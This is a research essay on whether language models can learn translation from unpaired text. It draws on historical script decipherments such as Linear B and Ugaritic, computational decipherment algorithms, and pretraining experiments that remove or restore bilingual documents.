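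Other researchers now combine back-translation with a large language model and a small amount of parallel text. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) start with 1,000 sentence pairs and a larger collection of unpaired text in languages such as Odia and Swahili. They use the unpaired text either to continue training the model to predict the next word, which should make it more fluent, or for back-translation, with regular returns to the real pairs to keep training stable. When the test resembled the training text, back-translation scored 7.7 to 16.4 points higher on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best version of back-translation also beat a model trained on ten times as many sentence pairs.

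This supports Christiano's point that fluency alone does not produce a translator, since the same sentences helped much more when the model had to translate them. But nobody could write the 1,000 pairs for Klingon. Developers would have to start from the model's own attempts, as Han and colleagues did, and would have no reference translations to check whether those attempts were good enough.

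## Historical cases: how lost scripts were read, by people and by machines

People who decipher ancient scripts have no reference translations either. They start with inscriptions no one can read and texts in languages they already know. Yet specialists can now read several of these scripts with confidence. The famous cases differ widely in how much the decipherers knew before they started.

### Linear B

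In 1900 Arthur Evans began finding clay tablets at Knossos, on Crete, in a script he named Linear B. Carl Blegen found hundreds more in 1939 at Pylos, on the Greek mainland. Nobody knew what language they recorded, and no tablet had a translation. But the tablets were obviously accounts, with numerals, small drawings of the goods and short upright strokes between words. Apart from the drawings, the script had nearly 90 signs. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with a sign for every word, so most probably stood for syllables.

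Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, spent the 1940s working out what she could from the tablets without guessing any sounds. She noticed sets of three words that began alike and ended differently. Four of them look like this in the modern transcription, which Kober did not have:

| First form | Second form | Third form |
|---|---|---|
| ko-no-so | ko-no-si-jo | ko-no-si-ja |
| a-mi-ni-so | a-mi-ni-si-jo | a-mi-ni-si-ja |
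| ru-ki-to | ru-ki-ti-jo | ru-ki-ti-ja |
| pa-i-to | pa-i-ti-jo | pa-i-ti-ja |

Kober assumed that the stem of each word ended in a consonant. One sign, standing for a consonant plus a vowel, must then cover the last sound of the stem and the first sound of the ending. In the first row the stem is konos-, so the signs we now read as "so" and "si" begin with the same consonant. The last two rows link "to" and "ti" in the same way. "Si" and "ti" also come before the same endings, so they probably share a vowel, as do "so" and "to". In 1948 Kober published a grid of ten signs, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, without knowing how any of them sounded.

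Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended the grid to most of the common signs. A grid like this makes the key much smaller. A complete grid with 12 consonants and 5 vowels would hold 60 signs. Without the grid, there would be 60! ways to assign the 60 syllables to the signs, and picking one would take about 272 bits. With it, a decipherer would only have to match the consonants to the rows and the vowels to the columns, which would take about 36 bits. The grid came from the tablets alone, given the assumption that the words took endings.

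Ventris needed the sounds of a few signs to name the rows and columns. One sign was common at the start of words but rare inside them, as a plain vowel would be in a syllabic script, so he guessed that it was "a". Two others looked like the signs for "na" and "ti" in a later script from Cyprus. Scholars had deciphered that script in the 1870s with the help of an inscription in Cypriot and Phoenician, so Ventris indirectly used a little parallel text. The sign in the same row as "na" and the same column as "ti" had to be "ni". One word from Knossos now read a-?-ni-?, and Ventris guessed that it was Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which Homer mentions. This gave him "so", and with the grid he could then read another word as ?-no-so, presumably Knossos.

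Place names give sounds but do not identify a language, because they often outlive the people who coined them. Word endings were more informative. Kober's triplets now looked like the names of towns followed by the words for a man and a woman of the town, with the Greek endings -ios and -ia. The words "to-so" and "to-sa" stood next to the totals and resembled Greek "tosos", meaning "so much". Ventris had expected a relative of Etruscan, and in June 1952 he called the Greek readings a "frivolous digression". But more of them kept appearing, and John Chadwick, a Cambridge philologist who joined him, recognised many as archaic Greek. "Ko-wo", for instance, means "boy" and corresponds to Homer's "kouros", which linguists had already concluded once contained a w.

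The classicist A. J. Beattie objected in 1956 that the spelling rules proposed for Linear B were so loose that one might find Greek words in almost any text. Under those rules, the script does not distinguish l from r and leaves out many consonants, so "pa-te" can be either "pater" (father) or "pantes" (all).

The best answer to this is a tablet that Ventris had not used. Blegen's team dug it up at Pylos in 1952, and in the spring of 1953 Blegen tried Ventris's values on it. Beside a drawing of a three-legged cauldron and the numeral 2, he read "ti-ri-po-de", Greek for "tripods" in the form used for exactly two things. "Qe-to-ro-we" (four-eared) stood beside a cup with four handles, "ti-ri-jo-we" (three-eared) beside one with three, and "a-no-we" (earless) beside one with none. For the first word alone, if the sign values were random choices among 60 syllables, the chance of its four signs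 spelling a given word would be about one in 13 million. Even if a hundred different spellings and words would have counted as a success, the chance would be about one in 130,000.

### A bilingual text and a close relative

Egyptian, unlike Linear B, could be compared with a translation. The Rosetta Stone, discovered in 1799, has the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Jean-François Champollion did not work out the system until 1822, partly because scholars had long believed that hieroglyphs stood for ideas rather than sounds. The Greek text helped him find the name of Ptolemy and read its signs. He also knew Coptic, the last form of Egyptian, which survived in the church. In one royal name he saw a picture of the sun followed by signs that ended in two s's. The Coptic for "sun" is "re", which suggested Ramesses.

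Scholars deciphered Ugaritic without a bilingual text, by comparing it with Hebrew, a close relative. The first tablets were found in Syria in 1929, and scholars could read them by 1932. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) describes how they did it. Charles Virolleaud counted only 30 different signs, which pointed to an alphabet, and the location suggested a Semitic language similar to Hebrew. Hans Bauer identified two letters by matching them to Hebrew letters that appeared in prefixes and suffixes in a similar pattern. He used these to find likely matches for Hebrew words, such as the word for "king". He then correctly guessed that a word carved on an axe meant "axe", but he got the sounds wrong, and Édouard Dhorme later corrected them.

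Bauer could tell from the object what the word meant while he still had its pronunciation wrong. With other scripts, the sounds are easier to recover than the meaning.

### Scripts that remain unread

Linear A is the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed. Many of its signs look like Linear B signs, so scholars can pronounce a good deal of it by assuming that the sounds stayed the same. This assumption has some support, since "pa-i-to", the Linear B spelling of Phaistos, also appears in Linear A. But specialists have not been able to agree on what language the words belong to.

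Scholars understand a few words in the Linear A accounts. "Ku-ro" stands at the end of lists, next to a number that is often the sum of the numbers above it, so it must mean something like "total". In the 1950s Cyrus Gordon compared it with the Semitic word "kull", meaning "all", and argued that the language was Semitic. His argument did not win general acceptance. One resemblance is weak evidence, because a short word can easily match something in a whole family of languages by chance. The surviving texts contain about 7,400 signs, more than enough to break a substitution cipher in English. But Shannon's unicity distance, which gives the length of text needed, assumes that the codebreaker knows which messages are likely, and nobody knows this for the language of Linear A.

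The seals of the Indus civilisation, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, offer even less to work with. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) puts the typical inscription at about five signs. There is no bilingual text, and nobody knows what language the people spoke. Many scholars favour an early relative of Tamil, and others a relative of Sanskrit.

Researchers disagree about whether the Indus signs are even writing. Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan* describes the alternative as "something more like a set of logos". In 2009, Rajesh Rao and colleagues tested this by measuring conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the next sign is given the current one. According to Observatory's *Dig Labs Collaborative Research*, the Indus signs fell within the range for natural languages and outside the range for DNA and computer code. Farmer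 and Sproat replied that symbols can have just as much structure without recording speech. Their objection also applies to attempts to find meaning in a model's activations, since regular patterns alone would not show that an activation stands for something a person could put into words.

### Foreign text as a cipher for English

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested treating a foreign text as English in code. Ravi and Knight (2011), in *Deciphering Foreign Language*, turned this into an algorithm. Let f be a foreign sentence and e a possible English original. The program looks for the encoding θ that maximises

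∏ Σ P(e) P_θ(f | e),

where the product runs over the foreign sentences and the sum over all possible English ones. P(e) is the plausibility of the English sentence according to a language model, and P_θ(f | e) is the probability that the encoding turns e into f. In the encoding, each English word becomes a foreign word or disappears, extra words can appear, and neighbouring words can change places. The program starts with a rough table of word translations. It uses the table to estimate how likely each English original is, recalculates the table from those estimates and repeats.

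Ravi and Knight began with an easier test, replacing each English word in a text with its own code. A related method, which revises its guesses by picking new ones at random in proportion to their probability, deciphered 60% of the words from 9,000 words of coded text and 80% from 100,000. Its mistakes were similar to those of the later neural systems. It read "three families living here?" as "three brothers living here?" and "after five" as "after thirty".

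They then translated real Spanish. For short time expressions such as "last year", the program scored 48.7 BLEU, compared with 88.0 for a system trained on parallel text. For film subtitles it scored 19.3, compared with 63.6. On the time expressions, training on 10,000 unpaired Spanish phrases worked about as well as training on 200 to 500 translated ones.

Even these scores relied on a lot of help. Ravi and Knight told the program that numerals translate as themselves, and for the time expressions they replaced the names of months with a common label. They made both texts by splitting a parallel collection, so the subject matter matched closely. The subtitles included only sentences that occurred more than ten times, with a vocabulary of 411 English words and 562 Spanish ones.

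Aron (2011) quoted another researcher in New Scientist who found the method promising but unproven. That researcher's team matched words by when they became common in the news, such as "tsunami" and the Spanish "maremoto", which both spiked after the disasters of 2004 and 2011. Ravi told Aron that his own team's method could "totally" translate an alien language, but the experiments give little reason to think so, because aliens would not share our numerals or news.

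### Ugaritic with the help of Hebrew

A year earlier, Snyder and colleagues had tested a program on a real ancient language, Ugaritic. They gave it 7,386 different Ugaritic words and the vocabulary of the Hebrew Bible, whose words were already divided into prefixes, stems and suffixes. The program had to find each Ugaritic word's Hebrew cognate, the word descended from the same ancestor.

They explain the idea with English written in numerals. Suppose 15234, 1525 and 4352 are three words. The first two both begin with 152, and their endings are 34 and 5. If these endings are "-ed" and "-s", then 3 is e, 4 is d and 5 is s. The third word now reads "des2", which must be "desk", so 2 is k. The first two then read "?sked" and "?sks", or "asked" and "asks". Working out the endings identifies some of the letters, which then help identify whole words.

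The program combines these clues in one probability. For a pair of stems, one Ugaritic and one Hebrew, it is proportional to

count(pair) + α · p(e₁) p(e₂) ⋯ p(eₖ).

The count is the number of other words in which the program currently uses the same pair. The e's are the letter changes that turn one stem into the other, p gives their probabilities, and α sets how much weight those probabilities get. A pair therefore scores well if it recurs often or if it needs only likely letter changes. The program reanalyses one word at a time, choosing among the possible analyses in proportion to their probability, and updates the letter-change probabilities as it goes. It also strongly favours matching each letter with only one or two others.

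Snyder and colleagues report that their program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters correctly and found the right Hebrew cognate for 60.4% of the words that have one. A simpler program, which treated Ugaritic as Hebrew written in a letter-substitution cipher, matched 22 letters correctly but found the right cognate for only 28.8% of those words. They used the simpler program's results as the starting point for their own.

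However, only 2,155 of the Ugaritic words had identified Hebrew cognates, so the program found the right counterpart for about 1,300 words, or 18% of the vocabulary. Cognates can also differ in meaning. For example, the German word "Gift" means "poison".

### Ugaritic and Linear B by minimum-cost flow

*Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) presents a method meant to work for more than one script. The program alternates between two steps. It first trains a neural network to spell out words of the known language from words of the lost one, using its current guesses about which words match. It then revises those guesses for the whole vocabulary at once.

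To do this, the program scores every possible pair by the average number of letters it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the network's spelling into the known word. It then chooses a fixed number of pairs with the lowest total score, normally using each word only once. This is a minimum-cost flow problem, similar to finding the cheapest way to send goods through a transport network.

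Matching all the words together can change the answer. Suppose one lost word is at distance 1 from "Knossos" and 2 from "Amnisos", while another is at distances 2 and 5. Both are closest to "Knossos". If the program matches the first word with "Knossos", it must match the second with "Amnisos", and the total distance is 6. Swapping them reduces the total to 4, so the program matches the second word with "Knossos". It then mixes the new matches with the old ones to avoid settling on an answer too early, resets the neural network and starts again.

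On Ugaritic, the program found 65.9% of the cognates without being given the Hebrew prefixes and suffixes that the earlier program had needed. When Luo and colleagues removed all the words without a cognate, the figure rose to 93.5%. On Linear B, the program matched 84.7% of words to their Greek counterparts when every word had one. A harder test used only Greek proper names, which left about half of the Linear B words without a counterpart. In that test, it matched 67.3%.

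The harder test imitates Ventris's use of place names but leaves out most of his difficulties. Luo and colleagues took their 919 words from a published Linear B lexicon and dropped those with uncertain translations. All 455 names on the Greek list therefore had a match among the Linear B words, whereas Ventris had to guess that a tablet might mention Amnisos. They also specified that the language was Greek, while Ventris had spent years looking for a link with Etruscan, and they adjusted the program to favor matches with about two Greek letters for each sign.

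### Texts without spaces or a known relative

In *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2020), the same three researchers and two colleagues later tried to relax these conditions. They worked with inscriptions that have few or no spaces between words. Their program considers all the ways to divide an inscription into stretches that each match a known word and letters that match nothing. It favours divisions in which the matches are probable, and incurs a penalty if the matches cover too little of the text.

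It also uses facts about how sounds change. It describes each sound by features, such as whether the lips close and whether the vocal cords vibrate. B and p share most of their features, so the program readily matches one with the other, but k rarely turns into m. Another penalty discourages solutions in which a sound disappears altogether, because languages tend to keep about the same number of sounds.

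The main test was Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that scholars can read. The program succeeded if the right word was among its ten best guesses. When the text had no spaces and the program had no knowledge of the letters, it succeeded 82.0% of the time using Proto-Germanic, the reconstructed ancestor of Gothic, 21.3% using Old Norse, and only 4.6% using Old English. Old Norse and Old English are also Germanic, so even a fairly close relative may not be close enough for the method to work well.

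If no one knows which language is related to the lost one, one can try many languages and see which lets the program match the most text with the most confidence. This pointed to Hebrew as a relative of Ugaritic and to Proto-Germanic as a relative of Gothic. But the Gothic comparison somewhat favored the Germanic languages, because their word lists contained only words with known matches in the Gothic text, while the lists for unrelated languages contained common words from the Book of Genesis.

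People in Spain wrote Iberian before the Roman conquest. Scholars know roughly how it sounded but still don't know what it means. When Luo and colleagues compared it with other languages, none stood out. Basque did slightly better than the rest, perhaps because its sounds are similar, but they did not take this as strong evidence that the two languages are related. Most specialists now hold the same view.

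The program could still match Iberian personal names with their Latin spellings. The right name was among its top ten guesses 60% of the time, or 75% when it was given the letters' sounds. Latin and Iberian are unrelated, so a program can match names correctly in a language that no one understands.

### What happens without the built-in assumptions

The researchers removed at least one assumption from each of the four programs and measured the effect. The Gothic scores here come from a test with Old Norse in which three-quarters of the spaces were present.

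| Program and test | Assumption removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi and Knight, Spanish time expressions | The output is a complete English phrase seen in training | 48.7 BLEU | 44.6 BLEU |
| Snyder and colleagues, Ugaritic | Each letter matches very few others | 60.4% | 46.1% |
| Luo and colleagues (2019), Ugaritic | Matching letters come in the same order | 65.9% | 0.0% |
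| The same | Each letter depends mainly on its direct counterpart | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| The same | Words match one to one, with repeated rematching | 65.9% | 8.6% |
| Luo and colleagues (2020), Gothic | Similar sounds match | 43.5% | 30.7% |
| The same | Sounds rarely disappear | 43.5% | 0.0% |

A program that scored zero may have had sufficient texts but failed to find the solution they determined, as happened with word vectors for Finnish. The last row suggests that the rule about disappearing sounds was substituting for knowledge of how the letters sounded. When the Gothic program was given the sound of every letter, it scored 69.5% without the rule and 68.2% with it.

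These assumptions are particularly clear examples of structural priors, and linguists had good reasons for them. Related languages descend from a common ancestor through fairly regular changes in sound, so corresponding words keep their letters in nearly the same order. A neural network's activations and English sentences have no such common ancestor, so translating between them requires other assumptions, supported by different evidence.

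All of the programs relied on a known language that resembled the lost one, except when matching names. Human decipherers have rarely succeeded without one either. Sumerian, which has no known relatives, is an exception, and its decipherers had the help of Babylonian scribes' lists of Sumerian words with translations.

### A language model and the Indus seals

On 24 November 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator had deciphered the Indus script with Anthropic's Claude. According to National Geographic, they assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals contain names and titles. Claude judged what each sign depicts, such as a fish, and translated that into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then compared how well names in each language fitted the seals. Tamil names fitted best, and Raj says the readings cover nearly two-thirds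 of the inscriptions.

As a control, they scrambled the signs on the seals and ran the comparison again, expecting the readings to disappear. This tests only whether the order of the signs matters, which was not in dispute. The signs could follow a regular pattern whether the seals' owners spoke Tamil or another language.

In a more revealing control, Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran Japanese through the same code and got a reading from the same seal. Nobody thinks the seals are in Japanese, so the method can produce a reading when the language is wrong. Even if each of the 150 signs that Raj claims to have deciphered could stand for only ten words, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible keys, and five-sign texts offer little context for choosing between them.

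Rao, who has studied the script computationally since 2009, told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods out of hand but that "we do need rigor and peer review".

### Confirmation without an answer key

Champollion's system passed a test like that of the tripod tablet in 1866, when Karl Richard Lepsius found a second long decree in Greek and Egyptian at Tanis. Scholars could read the Egyptian by Champollion's method and compare the result with the Greek. Such a test is convincing because the decipherment was made before the evidence was found, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit.

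In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London tested the decipherment of Assyrian cuneiform without a new bilingual text. It had four scholars translate the same long inscription separately and submit their versions under seal. The translations agreed closely enough to persuade most doubters. Their agreement was weaker evidence than a new bilingual text would have been, because the four had read each other's earlier work and could have shared its mistakes. Comparing the answers of several language models has the same weakness, because the models learn from much of the same text.

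Confirming a few words also needs to support the reading of the others. The signs in "ti-ri-po-de" have the same sounds in thousands of other Linear B words, so a few drawings of pots supported the reading of tablets about land and sheep. Checking some of a model's internal states against known facts would support a reading of its other states only if those states used the same components with the same meanings. In the diamond vault, even a human simulator would pass every such check.

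Even for Linear B, the drawings confirmed only some meanings. The tripod tablet describes some cups as "me-zo-e" and others as "me-wi-jo", and the drawn handles and the numerals do not explain the difference. Scholars know that "me-zo-e" means "larger" and "me-wi-jo" means "smaller" because the words resemble the later Greek "meizon" and "meion". This kind of comparison would not be possible for "great success" and "minor success" in Christiano's Klingon example, because there is no later form of Klingon.

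## Controlled pretraining: do language models learn to translate from separate texts?

The developers of a large language model can't list every text it learned from, as a decipherer can for a reading, because no one has read the hundreds of billions of words they train it on. Han and colleagues suspected that GPT-3, which could translate when prompted, had learned to do so partly from translations scattered through its web text. Researchers can investigate this by searching a model's training text for translations, or by training a new model with the translations removed. The second approach is closer to the Klingon case, in which a model learns two languages from texts that never mix.

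### Accidental translations in PaLM's training text

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training text of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. They divided the text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens (words or word pieces) and used a program to label the language of each token. About 1.4% of the passages combined English with one of 44 other languages. They searched these for pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of all passages.

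That small share contained more than 30 million translated pairs. Each of the 44 languages had thousands, and the most common ones had more than a million. The pairs were good enough to train a translator. A supervised French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

To find out how much such pairs matter, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, each time replacing one more kind of text with other text. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt:

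| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without passages that contain translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| Without any passages in other languages | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up only about 0.5% of the training examples, yet the smaller model lost more than half its score without them. The larger model lost about two points, or three when the prompt included five examples. Perhaps larger models learn more from separate texts, or perhaps they make better use of whatever the filters missed. In the last row, the larger model was supposed to have trained only on English, but it still translated from languages that use the Latin alphabet. The filters had probably missed some text in those languages, and words that resemble English ones would also have helped.

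### Removing every bilingual document

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, ran a more thorough version of this experiment. They trained twelve models from scratch, each with 1.35 billion parameters. The training data was web text in English and either French, German or Spanish, with 60 billion tokens in each language.

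A program estimated the language of every sentence and flagged a document if a second language made up more than about 2% of it. A large language model then checked the flagged documents and sorted the bilingual ones into three groups. Parallel documents, such as an Airbnb listing in French and English or a thesis with two abstracts, made up 14%. In 72%, the languages were mixed without translation, as in an English article that quotes a foreign song. In the remaining 14%, the texts in the two languages were unrelated, as when a French notice about Flash Player appeared on an English page about forest fires. Bilingual documents made up about 2% of all the text, so only about 0.3% of it was parallel.

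For each pair of languages, Shao and colleagues trained one model on all the text, one without any bilingual documents, one with only the parallel documents put back, and one with only the mixed-language documents put back. They tested translation with five examples in the prompt:

| Direction | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel documents restored | Mixed-language documents restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
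| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Reported average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

Removing the bilingual documents cut the average by more than half, and including the parallel ones recovered most of the loss. (The last three reported averages are slightly lower than the 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8 calculated from the rows, but the pattern is the same.) Hidden supervision therefore accounts for much of these models' ability to translate.

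Shao and colleagues conclude that the mixed-language documents contributed little. That is true for German, but the Spanish-to-English score nearly doubled when they put those documents back. They trained only one model for each condition, so some of the increase may be chance. A model may also be able to learn what some foreign words mean from an English discussion that uses them.

The models trained without bilingual documents still scored well above zero. They may have learned to translate by learning each language separately, as Christiano hoped, but the languages also share an alphabet and many word pieces, and the filter could miss small amounts of bilingual text. For example, an English sentence that explains one German word would probably count as English, so a document with a few such sentences would stay in the training data.

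Other abilities changed much less. In one test, the models read a passage in one language and answered a question about it in another, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. In a similar test, where the answer was in the same language as the passage, it rose from 21.7% to 23.2%. Scores on tests of reasoning and understanding also stayed about the same, but this is limited evidence because most of those tests use one language at a time, so a model could pass the German version using only what it had learned from German. Several scores were also close to guessing, so they had little room to fall. On a test with two possible answers, for instance, the models were right 48% to 56% of the time.

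### Answering in the wrong language and translating badly

The drop in BLEU combines two failures. Shao and colleagues examined 1,000 translations from English to German. The model trained on all the text answered in German 86.6% of the time, but the one trained without bilingual documents did so only 43.6% of the time and otherwise mostly returned English. When it did answer in German, its translations scored 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the first model. Either failure alone would have roughly halved the score, and restoring the parallel documents fixed both.

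The German answers usually kept the main event but lost detail. One omitted "immediately" from "The students should receive a grant immediately". Another changed a hero to "his kids and his wife" into a hero to his family and his wife.

Answering in English looks like a failure of elicitation, in which the model can translate the sentence but the prompt doesn't get it to. PaLM had this problem. When Briakou and colleagues asked it to translate from English with prompts such as "French:", it answered in the right language 69% of the time. When they used the language's own name for itself, as in "Français:", this rose to 97%, and the average chrF score, which is based on overlapping sequences of characters, rose from 31.1 to 45.0. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM almost always used the right language and the wording no longer mattered. A tester who had tried only the first prompt would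 have greatly underestimated how well PaLM could translate.

In Shao and colleagues' experiment, however, the prompts already contained five examples. If their model could translate the sentences it left in English, eliciting that ability would have required a stronger method than prompting.

The loss of detail looks more like missing knowledge. A model that writes "family" for "kids" is translating into the right language but gets the word wrong. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two models may have answered in German for different sentences. But the examples resemble the errors of earlier unsupervised systems, which confused words that appear in similar contexts, such as "four" and "eight".

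### English and Finnish with and without parallel text

In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) examined the internal representations of similar models. They trained four models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with parallel text making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the total. Finnish is a hard case, and Søgaard and colleagues got almost every word wrong when they tried to match its word vectors with English ones without a starting dictionary.

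The similarity between English and Finnish representations was about the same in all four models. Leino and Tiedemann measured it by running 20,000 translated sentence pairs through each model and averaging the activations for each sentence. They then looked for combinations of English activations that correlated with combinations of Finnish ones. Every model's score peaked in its middle layers at about 0.7, out of a possible 1 for a perfect correspondence. An untrained model scored far lower, as did the trained models when the sentences were wrongly paired.

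In a second experiment, Leino and Tiedemann added a fixed vector to the activations while a model was continuing an English story, which made it continue in Finnish. The Finnish text was nearly as fluent as when the whole story was in Finnish, and it had some connection to the English plot. This worked about equally well for all four models. It therefore seems possible to change the output language without erasing the content. Shao and colleagues did not try this on the sentences their model left in English.

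Parallel text did have small effects. The model with 5% continued the stories more coherently early in training, and the models with parallel text had slightly fewer neurons that responded mainly to one language.

The average cosine between a sentence's activations and those of its translation, a common measure of alignment, turned out to be unreliable. It was higher for translations than for random pairs of sentences, but the untrained model also showed a clear gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model learned a shared representation. Translations often contain the same names, which use the same word pieces, so their vectors are similar before training. Training also pushed all the vectors into a small region, which raised the cosine even for unrelated sentences.

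The model with 0% parallel text had probably seen some anyway. Leino and Tiedemann note that their web text may contain translations. It came from the same family of web collections that Shao and colleagues used, where about 0.3% of the text was parallel. That was enough to raise the average BLEU score by about ten points. If the Finnish text was similar, the experiment compares training on a little parallel text with training on more. To keep the subject matter constant, Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's training text from the parallel collection, so the 0% model saw sentences from that collection, though not next to their translations.

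They did not test translation, so their results don't contradict those of Shao and colleagues. Their main measure also needs known translations to find the matching combinations. A high score shows that a map between the two languages exists, but not that the model uses it.

### Artificial copies of one language

A model may fail to connect two real languages because they don't match well enough. Researchers can rule this out by training a model on two copies of English that share no symbols. Every word then has a counterpart with exactly the same use, so the two copies match as closely as any structural prior about how languages correspond could require.

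K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, made such a copy, called Fake-English, by replacing every character in English Wikipedia text with a different one. They trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, on Fake-English and a second language. They then trained it further on labelled examples in one language and tested it in the other. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

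After training on Fake-English examples, a model was correct 78.0% of the time in Fake-English and 77.5% of the time in ordinary English, so it had connected the two copies almost perfectly for this task. Training on Fake-English instead of English lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish and from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi, so shared spelling contributed very little to the transfer between languages.

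Shared structure contributed more. When K and colleagues shuffled the word order in the pretraining text, accuracy fell to 62.5% for Spanish and 43.1% for Hindi. When they replaced the Spanish or Hindi text with words drawn at random at their original frequencies, accuracy fell to about 36%, hardly better than guessing.

*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) reported a less encouraging result. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on English books, randomly assigning each passage to one of two copies of English. The copies therefore matched in vocabulary, grammar and subject matter, but contained different passages. In an earlier experiment, *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020), both copies contained the same Bible verses.

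Schäfer and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. A model trained on all the text in one language reached 21.9, and one trained on only half the text reached 25.3. The model trained on two equal copies reached 26.1, so the second copy did not help, even though it contained just as much information about English. The vectors for corresponding words in the two copies had an average cosine of only 0.02.

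A model can fail to learn a translation even when its training texts contain enough information to work it out. That is almost certainly the case here, since ordinary English is very unlikely to have an exact symmetry, and so a codebreaker with both copies could find the correct dictionary between them. The model didn't find it because its training didn't require it to. It could predict the next word in each copy by learning English twice, which is the problem Christiano described for English and Klingon.

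When one copy was much more common than the other, with a split of 90% to 10%, the average cosine similarity between corresponding words rose to 0.28. Perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that tenth of the text alone. Schäfer and colleagues also found that the two versions of a passage would change the model in similar directions during training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for equal copies. What the model learned from the common copy therefore also helped with the rare one.

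With ten equal copies, learning one copy also helped the model learn the others, presumably because a small model lacks the capacity to learn English ten times. Both results suggest that a model connects two languages when it can't easily learn them separately. Training for longer on two equal copies did not help.

It is not clear why K and colleagues found such good transfer, but they used a different kind of model and a different test. Their copies may also have shared some special symbols, such as the one that marks a missing word, and Schäfer and colleagues list shared symbols among the things that help a model connect languages. Schäfer and colleagues could not establish that an uneven split improves alignment for real languages. If it does, the developers of the Klingon model could encourage alignment just by changing how much of each language they use.

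### The same sentences, paired or scattered

A parallel document gives a model two things at once: the same content in both languages, and the two versions side by side. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, separated these. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters, mostly on English, and added Indonesian and Chinese text in different ways. These are the BLEU scores for Indonesian, with no examples in the prompt:

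| Added text | Indonesian to English | English to Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Foreign sentences only | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Foreign sentences and their English translations, scattered | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| The same sentences, each next to its translation | 27.5 | 22.0 |

The last two models were trained on the same sentences for the same length of time. Putting each sentence next to its translation nearly doubled the score for translation into English. In the other direction, the model trained on adjacent translations was usable, while the one trained on scattered sentences failed. Scattering may also have done some harm, since a random English sentence followed each foreign one, which could teach a model that the two are unrelated.

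Qorib and colleagues also compared individual words in models trained without any added parallel text. The models were more likely to translate a word correctly if it had appeared at least once in the same 2,048-token stretch as its translation than if it was equally frequent but had not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that these accidental co-occurrences help models translate the particular words involved.

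A model can learn to translate from scattered translations if there are a lot of them. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on English web pages and machine translations of them into French, without deliberately putting any page next to its translation. Its translation score, averaged over both directions, was 19.3 after 120 billion tokens and 22.4 after 200 billion. This is better evidence for learning from separate texts than the table above, but it is also an unusually easy case. The French pages had the same content as the English ones, which independently written pages would not, and a machine translator tends to translate a given phrase the same way each time.

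Both papers also show that a low score can be misleading. Huang and colleagues trained another model with every page next to its translation. After 80 billion tokens it scored 0.2, worse than the model that saw the pages separately. But when they took the same model at 60 billion tokens and trained it on separate pages for the next 20 billion, it scored 29.5. A model trained only on separate pages scored 17.8 after the same total amount of training, so the first model must have learned a lot from the paired pages that the score of 0.2 did not reflect.

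Qorib and colleagues found an even sharper contrast. In the last stage of training, they gave one model only translations from Indonesian to English, and it scored 41.9 in that direction and 0.02 in reverse. Another model, trained from English to Indonesian, scored 44.2 and 0.07. Adding five examples to the prompt did not help. If these models had learned a general correspondence between the two languages, one would expect them to translate at least somewhat in both directions. Either they had learned something narrower, or the last stage of training had made the general knowledge very hard to elicit.

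### Translation develops inside the model before it appears in the output

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, tracked how translation develops during training. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saved 200 copies along the way. They gave each copy five example pairs, such as "field" and "Feld", and then tested it on translating single words.

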